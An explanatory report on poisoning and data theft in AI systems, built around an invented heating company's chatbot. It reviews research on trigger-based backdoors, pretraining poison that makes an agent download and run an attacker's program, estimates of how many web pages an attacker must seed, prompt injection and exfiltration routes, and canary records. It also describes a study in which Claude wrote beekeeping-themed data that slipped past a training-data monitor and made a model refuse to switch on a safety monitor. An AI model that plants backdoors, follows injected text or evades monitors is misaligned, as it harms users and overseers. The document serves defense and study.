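# Data poisoning, data theft through chatbots, and canary records for detecting leaks from AI systems

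## Where an AI system's data can be corrupted or leak

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Its behavior depends on the text it learned from and on any data its operators give it later, such as product manuals or a customer's order history, so the data needs protecting as much as the code does. Some attackers plant corrupt material so that the system gives false answers or does things its owner never intended. Others use the system to extract private material that it has learned or can look up. Defenders have several tools, including a very old one called a canary, which is a unique artificial string, record or file planted so that its appearance somewhere else reveals a leak.

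*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers by what they control. An attacker may be able to alter part of the training data, the model itself, or the documents and web pages the model takes in while it runs. Most people can only send the model questions, but that is sometimes enough to steal data.

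### A company chatbot, stage by stage

Tarn Heating, an invented company, sells and services home boilers and wants a chatbot that can answer warranty questions and book engineers. Its customer files hold names, addresses and, for people who are out at work all day, the codes to the key boxes by their front doors.

Tarn licenses a model from a developer that has already done the pretraining, the first and by far the largest training run, on general text that the developer scraped mostly from the web. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, and no part of that list corresponds to a document that Tarn could open and check. Tarn then pays for fine-tuning, a much shorter run on a few thousand examples that it picks from its old customer chats. This run adjusts the weights toward Tarn's tone and procedures.

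After that the weights stay fixed, and the rest of the data comes in while the chatbot is running. Manuals, price lists and warranty terms sit in a knowledge base, a document store that the system searches whenever a customer asks something. The system passes the best-matching passages to the model along with the question. This design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets Tarn correct a price by editing a document, with no new training. The passages become part of the model's context, which is all the text it works from when it writes an answer. The context also includes the customer's messages and Tarn's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. The context disappears when the chat ends, but a system with a memory can save notes for next time, such as "prefers morning visits".

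Tarn also connects its chatbot to the booking calendar, the customer database and an outgoing mailbox. A chatbot that calls tools like these and uses the results to choose its next step is an agent. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a review of threats to generative AI, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the move from producing text to taking actions as a change in the security problem, because file access, credential retrieval or a payment may go through before anyone checks it. Without tools, Tarn's chatbot could at worst say something it should not, but with a mailbox it can send the key-box codes to a stranger.

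At each stage a defender needs to know who can put text in and who can get text out.

| Stage | Who can write to it | Who can read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anyone who can publish on a page that the developer's crawler collects | Anyone who can question the model, and anyone who holds a copy of the weights |
| Fine-tuning examples | Tarn's staff and contractors, and the customers whose old chats became examples | Every user of the chatbot, through its answers |
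| Knowledge base | Staff, suppliers who send in manuals, customers if Tarn indexes their reviews | Anyone whose question brings up the passage |
| Context | Tarn, the customer, and the author of anything the system fetches | The customer, the firm that hosts the model, and staff who can open the logs |
| Memory | Anyone whose text enters a chat from which the system saves notes | The same customer later on, or other customers if the system mixes up accounts |
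| Connected tools | Anyone who can email Tarn or change a record that a tool returns | Whoever receives what the tools send |

Outsiders appear in the middle column of every row. Tarn can shorten some of these entries, for instance by leaving reviews out of the knowledge base. It can do nothing about the pretraining text, which the developer collected before Tarn became a customer. Vassilev and colleagues point out that few developers publish key details of their sources.

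### Corrupting what the model learns or looks up

Data poisoning means planting material in the data a model trains on or looks up so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Pretraining data is vulnerable because it is collected from so many sources. Some publishers of training datasets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves, so an attacker can buy a listed domain and put new content there. The attacker may not need many pages, since 250 documents were enough in one 2025 experiment.

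Fine-tuning data is far smaller, but more of it is handled by people who can be identified. A contractor preparing Tarn's examples could slip in a few dozen invented chats in which the customer uses a certain odd phrase and the agent approves a full refund. Tarn would test the finished chatbot with ordinary questions and get ordinary answers, but months later somebody could type the phrase and collect the money. A hidden behavior that appears only when a certain input is present is called a backdoor, and the input is its trigger. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or Tarn's own staff would set it off by accident. Poisoning can also work without a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues use the term targeted poisoning for an attack that changes the model's output on a small number of chosen cases. At Tarn, that might mean steering everyone who asks about a particular valve to one dealer. The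 contractor could also leave the data alone and hand back a tampered model, which the NIST taxonomy classifies separately as model poisoning.

Researchers measure such attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack produces the intended behavior. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an attempt. If the phrase wins a refund in 60 of 100 chats that contain it, the rate is 60 percent. If the researcher had counted all of Tarn's chats that week, the rate for the same backdoor would have been negligible.

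Sources differ on what to call the corruption of a chatbot's knowledge base. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "data poisoning" for training data. They classify attacks by what the attacker controls, which in this case is a document that the model takes in at run time, so they count a corrupted document store as indirect prompt injection. This is consistent, but it groups false information with text that works as a command, and the two are rather different. A supplier's manual with the wrong boiler pressure contains no instruction, and the chatbot repeats the wrong figure just as it would have repeated the right one. For people guarding the documents, it is more useful to call this poisoning too, and to keep "prompt injection" for commands.

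Prompt injection, in that sense, is text that enters as data and that the model follows as an instruction. It is possible because a language model receives Tarn's system prompt, the customer's question and a page from a supplier's manual as a single run of text, with no reliable marker separating instructions from data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a web form passes what a visitor types to a database as a command. The injection is direct when the customer types it into the chat, and indirect when it arrives in an email, web page or file that somebody else wrote. The customer is often the victim of an indirect injection. For example, a line hidden in a manual could direct the chatbot to find out the customer's address and pass it on.

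### Getting private data out

Exfiltration is moving private data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. A thief who is chatting with Tarn's bot can read the data in its answer. An attacker who doctored a manual is not in the conversation, so they need another way to receive the data. The chatbot might send it in an email, or produce a link or image whose web address contains the stolen text. When the customer's browser loads the image, it sends that text to the attacker's server. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant disclosed in 2025, involved a similar route.

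What Tarn can do about a leak depends on where the data was stored. If Tarn fine-tuned a model on an old chat containing a customer's key-box code, the code may now be in the model's weights. This is called memorization, in which a model retains particular training text closely enough to reproduce or recognize it. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) calls memorization unintended when the data is unrelated to the task and could not make the model more accurate, as is the case with a key-box code. Tarn cannot delete the code directly from the weights, but it can retrain the model without those chats or try unlearning, a family of methods for removing knowledge from a trained model. However, Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks that recovered supposedly unlearned data.

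A leak from the context is usually easier to repair. The code was in a document, saved note or database row that the system had placed in the context, and the model repeated it. A user may get long stretches of database rows, or of a PDF that Tarn meant the chatbot only to summarize, just by asking. Once Tarn withdraws the document or limits whose questions can fetch it, later conversations no longer contain the code. Leaks from memory also belong here, since a saved note can leak only after the system has loaded it back into a context.

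The third route bypasses Tarn's chatbot. A bookkeeper pastes a spreadsheet of overdue accounts into a public chatbot to get help with the reminder letters. No attack is involved, but the spreadsheet is now on another company's servers, under that company's terms. If those terms permit training on user chats, the customers' details may end up in the weights of a model Tarn has never tested. Tarn would not find this leak by testing its own chatbot. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software helps by monitoring data as staff send it. It looks for sensitive data in use or in transit and logs, redacts or blocks it.

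These routes can be hard to tell apart after the fact. If a customer's real address appears in an answer, it may have come from the weights or the knowledge base, or the developer may have scraped it from an old phone directory. The model may even have guessed it. Vassilev and colleagues note that models asked for personal details sometimes assign them to the wrong person. An address that existed in only one place would identify the source.

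### Planted records before AI

People who publish facts have long used fake entries to detect copying, because a copied fact looks the same as one gathered independently. In the 1920s the mapmakers Otto Lindberg and Ernest Alpers put a hamlet called Agloe, an anagram of their initials, on a map of New York State, so that its appearance on a rival's map would be evidence of copying. The trap later became unreliable because a shop at the spot took the name Agloe General Store, which made the invented place more or less real.

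Telephone companies did the same with subscribers. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), a publisher had taken listings from a small Kansas telephone company's directory after the company refused to license them. Of the 46,878 listings in the publisher's white pages, 1,309 were identical to the Kansas company's, including four for people the company had made up. The copying was beyond doubt, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company because names, towns and telephone numbers in alphabetical order lack the originality that copyright requires. A planted entry can therefore show where data came from without proving that anyone broke the law.

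Owners of mailing lists seeded them with decoy addresses that routed mail back to the owner, so they could tell whether and how often a client used a list. ClickZ's *Direct Email Discipline* explained in 2000 that one letter to the decoy meant the renter had kept to the contract, while more than one meant a breach. An email service of the time let the owner set up a separate decoy for each rental, so an unauthorized message also identified the renter responsible.

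Intelligence agencies trace leaked documents by giving each suspect a slightly different version. The popular name for this method, the canary trap, comes from Tom Clancy's novel *Patriot Games* (1987). In the novel, each of 96 numbered copies of a secret paper has its own mix of reworded paragraphs, so a newspaper that quotes two or three of them reveals whose copy it saw. The method fails if suspects can swap versions. Tesla reportedly sent individually altered emails to its staff in 2008, but the company's general counsel forwarded his own copy, which gave would-be leakers a version that would not identify them.

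The practice of planting fake records in computer systems goes back at least to 1986, when Clifford Stoll, a programmer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used them to study an intruder, according to a press report that the mailing list Information Security News circulated in 2003. The word honeytoken dates from February 2003, when Augusto Paes de Barros used it in a message to a list of security professionals. It now usually means a credential, link or file that raises an alert when anyone uses or opens it. An article from Symantec (2003) gives the example of a hospital that adds a medical record for a "John F. Kennedy" to its database. No such patient exists, so an employee who opens the record is very probably snooping. Zeltser, in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, applies the idea to AI agents by adding a decoy entry to an agent's configuration file. The entry points to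 a tool server that the owner's agent never contacts.

The word "canary" came into software through *StackGuard*, a 1998 paper by Cowan, Pu and colleagues on defending against buffer overflows. In this attack, an attacker gives a program more input than it has set aside room for. The excess spills into neighboring memory and overwrites the return address, the location the program should go to next, so that it jumps to the attacker's code instead. Cowan and colleagues' compiler placed an extra value, the canary word, beside the return address, and the program checked it before jumping to that address. An attacker writing through memory in sequence could hardly reach the address without changing the canary. The program chose its canaries at random each time it started, to stop attackers from writing the expected value back in. Cowan and colleagues call the word "a direct descendent of the Welsh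 miner's canary", the caged bird that was overcome by bad air before the men were.

### Three uses, and one limit

People now plant canaries in AI systems for three purposes: to measure memorization, to raise an alarm, and to prove copying. Carlini and colleagues measure memorization by inserting random sequences into the training data, then checking whether the model assigns them a higher probability than similar sequences it never saw. These canaries can be gibberish because they don't need to fool anyone. A canary meant to raise an alarm must look worth stealing, sit where no one has an honest reason to touch it, and be monitored. A canary meant to prove copying must be unique, and its owner must keep a dated record of where it went. It doesn't need monitoring, and the evidence may surface years later.

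Tarn could invent a customer, Odile Farrant, with a phone number that belongs to no one, and use her record as a canary in any of the three. Each store needs a different invented customer, just as each suspect in a canary trap needs a different copy. If Odile were in the fine-tuning chats, the customer database and the list that Tarn shares with a parts supplier, and a stranger turned out to have her record, Tarn would know that something had leaked but not from which store.

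Canary records like Odile can detect a leak, but they can't keep a real customer's data from leaking. Symantec said of honeytokens, when the term was new, that they are not designed specifically to prevent attacks. StackGuard does halt a program before the attacker gains control, but it does so by checking the canary before the jump, and it shuts the program down because an unknown amount of memory is already corrupt. A chatbot leak seldom allows time for such a halt. A thief who takes one real record may never touch Odile's, and one who takes the whole file also gets the key-box codes. At best, Tarn finds out in time to change them.

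## Estimating how much poisoned text an attacker needs in pretraining data

Tarn Heating cannot inspect the text on which its developer pretrained the model, so it has to estimate how easily somebody could have poisoned that text. The estimate depends on how many poisoned documents a training set must contain before the model learns the behavior the attacker wants, and on the probability that a page planted on the web ends up in the training set. Dividing the first number by the second gives the number of pages the attacker has to plant. The calculation applies only to training, since poisoning a knowledge base takes far fewer documents.

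### 250 documents and a gibberish backdoor

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption an attacker needs more poisoned text to attack a larger model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. To separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

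The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce nonsense. The researchers trained three models for each combination of model size, training set and number of poisoned documents, 72 in all.

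Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of its output, which measures how unpredictable each token is and is high for gibberish. Instead of the usual attack success rate, they used the rise in perplexity after the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

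In a second experiment, the researchers resumed pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters from a saved midpoint. They used a different backdoor, a switch from English to German, and this time measured an attack success rate, the share of triggered passages in which the language switched. The share of poisoned documents in the text ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent across the runs, but the success rate at any point in training depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen so far. Each poisoned document was less effective when many were packed into the same training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior.

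### Why a count is worse news than a percentage

If an attacker needed 0.1 percent of the training text, poisoning the largest of these models would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. Poisoning the smallest would take about 7,000 documents. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, 250 are enough for both models. A bigger training set may even help the attacker, because a larger crawl offers more places to plant poisoned text.

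Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which counteracts the dilution expected from more clean text. Another likely reason dilution has little effect is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so billions of ordinary pages do nothing to correct what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, also determines whether an attack on fine-tuning succeeds. The threshold varies, and in *SilentCall* (2026), a backdoor in a tool-using agent never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

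An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to estimate the poison needed as a percentage of the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much the model's perplexity on clean text rose compared with a matching clean model. The rise roughly followed the formula *C* × ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* vary with the model's size and the stage of training. The exponent *a* was not a whole number, which is unexpected. A small dose of poison should move the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and a well-trained model is near a minimum of its error, where the error grows with the square of the distance moved, so the damage should grow as ε². Halder and colleagues prove that any smooth model of this kind gives whole-number exponents, and they trace the fractional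 one to rare, extreme examples in the training data.

The two results are consistent because general damage depends on the poison's share of the text, and Halder and colleagues needed larger shares than the backdoor experiments used. A few hundred documents among billions of tokens will not noticeably lower a model's general quality. Souly and colleagues ran one of their backdoored models through standard benchmarks and found no significant difference from the original.

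### A backdoor that makes an agent act

Gibberish is about the simplest output a backdoor can produce. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous backdoor in an agent that turns a user's request into commands for the user's computer. The trigger was supposed to make the agent issue a command that would download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

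The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using Alibaba's Qwen3 design and 100 billion tokens of web text for each. In the main experiment, 0.1 percent of the tokens were poison. The later training contained no poison. The models learned first from examples of good answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by trial and error on command-line tasks. An attacker who can only post on the web has no access to these later stages, so the backdoor is useful to such an attacker only if it survives them.

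Hu and colleagues compared poison written as mock conversations, in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant answered with the command, with poison written as ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the rule as if it were a fact. They also compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the company's own staff would type while working.

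At 4 billion parameters, after all the later training, poison that stated the rule succeeded 92.7 percent of the time with the file-path trigger and 10.5 percent with the unusual string. Poison that demonstrated the behavior succeeded 3.2 and 0.0 percent of the time, respectively. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations easily overwrites a learned reply but not a learned fact. This is a problem for developers who filter training text, because documents that state the rule read like any others and are much harder to pick out of a web crawl than mock conversations.

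For those percentages, Hu and colleagues ran about 1,000 requests per trigger 32 times each and counted a request as a success if the agent issued the command at least once. On a single try, the rates were 50.9 percent for the file path and 1.8 percent for the unusual string. The 32-try rate is more relevant to an attacker who can wait for a popular agent to meet the trigger many times, while the single-try rate is closer to the risk for one user on one occasion. Successes with the unusual string were concentrated in a minority of requests. If every request had carried the same 1.8 percent risk, about 44 percent would have succeeded at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5 percent did.

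The later training hardly weakened the file-path backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its 32-try rate was 92.0 percent after the first stage, 91.3 percent after the second and 92.7 percent after the third. Before these stages it averaged 30.2 percent, because the model had not yet learned the test's conversation format. A developer who tested for backdoors straight after pretraining could have greatly underestimated this one. Without the trigger, the finished models issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of tries and did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

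Souly and colleagues had reported the opposite for their language-switching backdoor. A short fine-tuning run that taught the model to answer in English even when asked in German cut the success rate to almost nothing. But that run trained directly against the planted behavior. The later training in the agent experiment had no such target, and neither would a real developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does.

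### How far the 250 documents carry over

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller doses, and those tests are the best evidence on whether a few hundred documents could plant a backdoor of this kind. Their reported doses work out to about 200 tokens per document, compared with an average of 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so the table gives both documents and tokens. All of the agent results are for 4-billion-parameter models and poison that states the rule, and a request counts as a success if at least one of 32 tries succeeded.

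| Backdoor | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 600 million to 13 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) | 100 | 170,000 | No reliable backdoor |
| Gibberish, same models | 250 | 420,000 | Backdoor at every size |
| Agent command, file-path trigger (Hu and colleagues) | 250 | 50,000 | 0.0% |
| Agent command, unusual-string trigger | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% |
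| Agent command, unusual-string trigger | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% |
| Agent command, unusual-string trigger | 500,000 | 100 million | 20.0% |
| Agent command, file-path trigger | 500,000 | 100 million | 92.7% |

None of Hu and colleagues' five runs with 250 poisoned documents, which covered three model sizes and both triggers, produced a success after the later training. The run with 2,500 documents, which contained about as many poisoned tokens as the gibberish experiment, left a trace of a backdoor. Its success rate was 1.4 percent over repeated tries, or about 0.07 percent on a single try. The effect is very weak but probably real, because the same agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

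These low-dose results can't show whether the agent backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data, because each comes from a single run and results varied widely between runs. Even at the full dose, the three runs with the unusual string ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 percent, and the table's 20.0 percent is the highest of them. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the result was 20.8 percent in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens but 0.8 percent in the 4-billion model trained on 100 billion. Either dilution or noise could explain that gap. The figure of 250 documents is not a sound estimate for a backdoor that runs commands, which has so far worked reliably only with hundreds of thousands of short documents and the file-path trigger.

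### From a planted page to the training set

Anthropic, an AI developer that took part in the gibberish experiment with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, argues that an attacker's main problem has always been getting a page into the training set, not the number of documents. It notes that an attacker who could guarantee a place for one page could make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated this second number for public comment sections, where anyone can add text to a page that somebody else owns. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

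P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for pretraining, and found comment sections on 3.4 percent. For the second, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of such pages with their own, then ran the software developers use to extract plain text from web pages. The planted comments remained in 71.9 percent of cases. For the third, they applied the published filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Simple rules on length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8 percent of the pages. A language check passed 40.4 percent of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of what remained, leaving 5.5 percent of the pages.

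The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try to poison 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues also give an inclusion probability of 0.15 percent in their introduction, which would lower the number to about 167,000. They estimate a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

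Most of those 190,000 pages have no comment section, so attempts to post there fail at once and take the attacker very little effort. The attacker needs about 6,300 comments to appear on pages. However, many comment sections require an account. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker who posted only where no account was needed would have to try more than 800,000 pages, near the top of the range.

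A larger weakness of the calculation is that its two halves describe different kinds of poison. The 250 documents were long and ended in gibberish, while the comments that Graf and colleagues planted were fluent questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Souly and colleagues did not test how long a poisoned document has to be. If the number of tokens matters more than the number of documents, matching their 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 such comments in the final corpus, and attempts to poison more than 6 million pages. Gibberish would also be less likely to reach the training data. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training, and when Graf and colleagues simulated this, gibberish poison survived in only 1.2 percent of documents, compared with 65.3 percent for fluent claims that one product was better than another.

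Advertisements failed as another way to plant text on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly all the slots were empty because the archive saves a page before its scripts run, and those scripts fetch the advertisements. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared in sealed frames, whose contents are not part of the page's own text. The little text that appeared came from the advertising platforms, not the advertisers.

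Even if poisoned text reaches the corpus, it may not change the finished chatbot. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text with a small amount of poison that favored one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. They checked how often the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favoring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. With 0.1 percent poison, the largest model favored the attacker's company in 71.5 percent of comparisons, against 52.5 percent for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples, this gap of 19 percentage points shrank to less than 3.

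Graf and colleagues tested posting only on copies of the WordPress blogging software that they ran themselves, not on live websites, so nobody knows how many of the comments would have got past spam controls. Their filters came from a single published pipeline, and a commercial developer may use stricter or looser ones. The 0.13 percent is best read as a rough order of magnitude for one route into one kind of corpus.

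### Bought domains, hashes and provenance

The comment route is recent. An older route did not require the attacker to get past filters. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined buying domains that expired after the publisher compiled a dataset's list of web addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after the purchase receives the attacker's version. The paper calls this a split-view attack because the publisher and the user see different things at the same address.

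According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker could have poisoned about 40,000 images, or 0.01 percent of the captioned images listed in LAION-400M, for about $60. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described another attack, on collections such as Wikipedia, whose operators publish periodic snapshots of the site. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot remains in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page a few minutes later.

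Cryptographic hashes are a simple remedy for split-view poisoning. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different code. The dataset's publisher lists a hash beside each web address, and the user's software discards any download whose hash does not match. Pages also change for innocent reasons, so the check discards some harmless material too.

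A hash shows only that a page has not changed since the hash was calculated. If the page already contained a malicious comment when the crawler first downloaded it, the hash includes the comment and the check passes. The same is true of a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot. For comments, Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove or separately filter text written by visitors, give less weight to pages that accept comments without an account, and compare copies of the same page over time to spot new material.

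Several governments now recommend hashes as part of tracking where data came from. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, tells organizations to log the origin of their data and every later change to it. The log should be signed and append-only, meaning that people can add entries but not alter old ones, so that nobody can tamper with the data unnoticed. Whoever takes in a dataset should first check it for malicious material and sign it on arrival.

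For a company like Tarn, which buys a finished model, the guidance recommends asking the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. This is worth requesting, but because it covers only known problems, a developer could sign in good faith with 250 unnoticed poisoned documents in its corpus. Records of where the data came from are more useful later. If a security researcher discovers that a domain changed hands, a developer with good records can find out which of its models trained on that domain.

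### Do the results hold for much larger models?

All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those the leading developers sell. The largest model in the gibberish experiment had 13 billion parameters, and the largest agent had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for larger models or for more harmful behaviors.

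A rough bound helps with the first of these doubts. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, about 38 times the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used. If the count stays constant, 250 documents are still enough. If the pattern instead breaks down just beyond the tested range, and from there the attacker needs a constant percentage, the count rises to about 9,600 documents, or around 7 million attempted pages at the HALFLIFE rate. That is well above the range that Graf and colleagues call feasible, but 9,600 documents is still far fewer than the 6 million that a fixed 0.1 percent would require. For size alone to protect a model, it would have to raise the number of documents needed far more than any of these experiments suggests.

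It is less clear whether larger models retain poisoned behavior better or worse, because experiments have given opposite results. In the agent experiment, the success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues saw the reverse after fine-tuning. Their smallest model kept about 40 percent of its planted preference, and their two largest kept less than 15 percent. The planted behaviors differed, and a preference for one company may be easier to remove than a fixed response to a trigger. All three agent models also trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the rise shows the effect of increasing model size alone, whereas real developers increase the amount of training text too.

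It is less clear whether poisoning can produce more harmful behaviors. The agent backdoor needed far more documents than the gibberish one and produced only one fixed command. Hu and colleagues did not show that poison could plant a behavior that adapts to context, such as adding a different security flaw to each program a coding agent edits. They also note that many developers now train on high-quality text after pretraining, and that nobody knows how this affects the poisoning.

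Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed the evidence up to August 5, 2026 and found no documented real-world incident in which a dormant implant, a trigger and an agent with enough authority combined to cause widespread destruction. This is limited reassurance, because a backdoor that nobody has triggered would leave no incident to document.

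Tarn can neither measure this risk directly nor rule it out. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem for developers. Since nobody can guarantee clean pretraining data, they consider it more practical to control what the agent does. An agent that must ask a person before running a risky command, or that lacks permission to run it, is safer whether or not its training data was poisoned. Tarn therefore has reason to keep the key-box codes out of the chatbot's reach, whichever developer it buys from.

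## Checking fine-tuning data and finished models for poisoning

Tarn Heating has its own fine-tuning examples, so it can inspect them all before training, watch the training run for warning signs, and then probe the finished model. A company that downloads a model somebody else has already fine-tuned can only probe the finished model, because the publisher keeps the examples.

### Reading the examples

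Inspection works best against poison that follows a repeated pattern. Tarn's contractor, who wants an odd phrase to trigger a refund, has to put both the phrase and the refund in every invented chat. A program that listed all approved refunds and counted unusual phrases would show that the two occur together.

Larger developers also use a language model to screen training data for anything concerning. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested such a screen against a determined opponent. They asked a Claude model, made by their employer Anthropic, to write fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would deceive people and resist oversight. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data, and Claude could practice against that monitor.

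Each dataset could contain up to 5,000 examples, according to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), a news report on the study. The researchers rejected a dataset if the monitor flagged more than 10 percent of its rows or more than 100 rows, so a full-size dataset passed only if at most 2 percent of its rows were flagged. Several Claude agents worked in parallel, consulted a shared log of earlier attempts, and produced thousands of datasets. The researchers tested, among other things, whether the retrained model would sabotage a monitoring system, blame a colleague, try to preserve itself or put flaws in a program.

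With enough attempts, Claude produced some datasets that caused broader misalignment than those known in the research literature, with very few rows flagged. It mostly hid the behavior in fiction and role-play. One dataset consisted of questions and answers about a beekeeping school whose keepers interfere with the hive as little as possible. The assistant answered each question properly, but a model trained on the whole set later said it would not switch on a safety monitor. Screening rows one at a time cannot catch this, because no single row is objectionable.

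The game deliberately favored Claude, which had full access to the monitor and did not have to make its data resemble real training data. Tarn's contractor would have a harder job, since stories about beekeeping would stand out among chats about boilers. Developers that train on large amounts of creative writing are more exposed. Balcells Obeso and colleagues describe the monitor as one of several defenses, so the result doesn't show that such data would get past all of them.

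### Poison that works only in a mixture

A developer might train a trial model on a suspicious batch of data to see what it learns. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that such a trial can look clean even when the batch is dangerous.

Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists of integers contained no German. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's habits from unrelated output like this if both started from the same weights. But a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the 5,000 lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to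 72.0 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

The extra training time does not explain the change. A model trained only on the poisoned lists for the same number of steps gave no German answers, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced a rate of at most 4.0 percent. When the researchers kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the share of poison, the rate of German answers was zero with no poison, 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the examples were poisoned, and zero when all of them were.

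Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing lists) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the model could attribute the German to either one. Training favors the task, because it is the more prominent feature and a smaller change to the weights is enough. The German then fails to appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody is asking for lists of numbers. The clean examples contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In the formula, *L* is the share of the habit that the model shows when it meets the trigger in ordinary conversation:

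*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*_c))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*_c is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly the model resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 3 percent with no clean data, 37 percent with 1,000 closely matching clean examples and 76 percent with 100,000. With only 100 poisoned examples, *L* cannot exceed about 6 percent however much clean data there is. The formula fits the general pattern but not every result. For example, it doesn't explain why a smaller Google model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the habit from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

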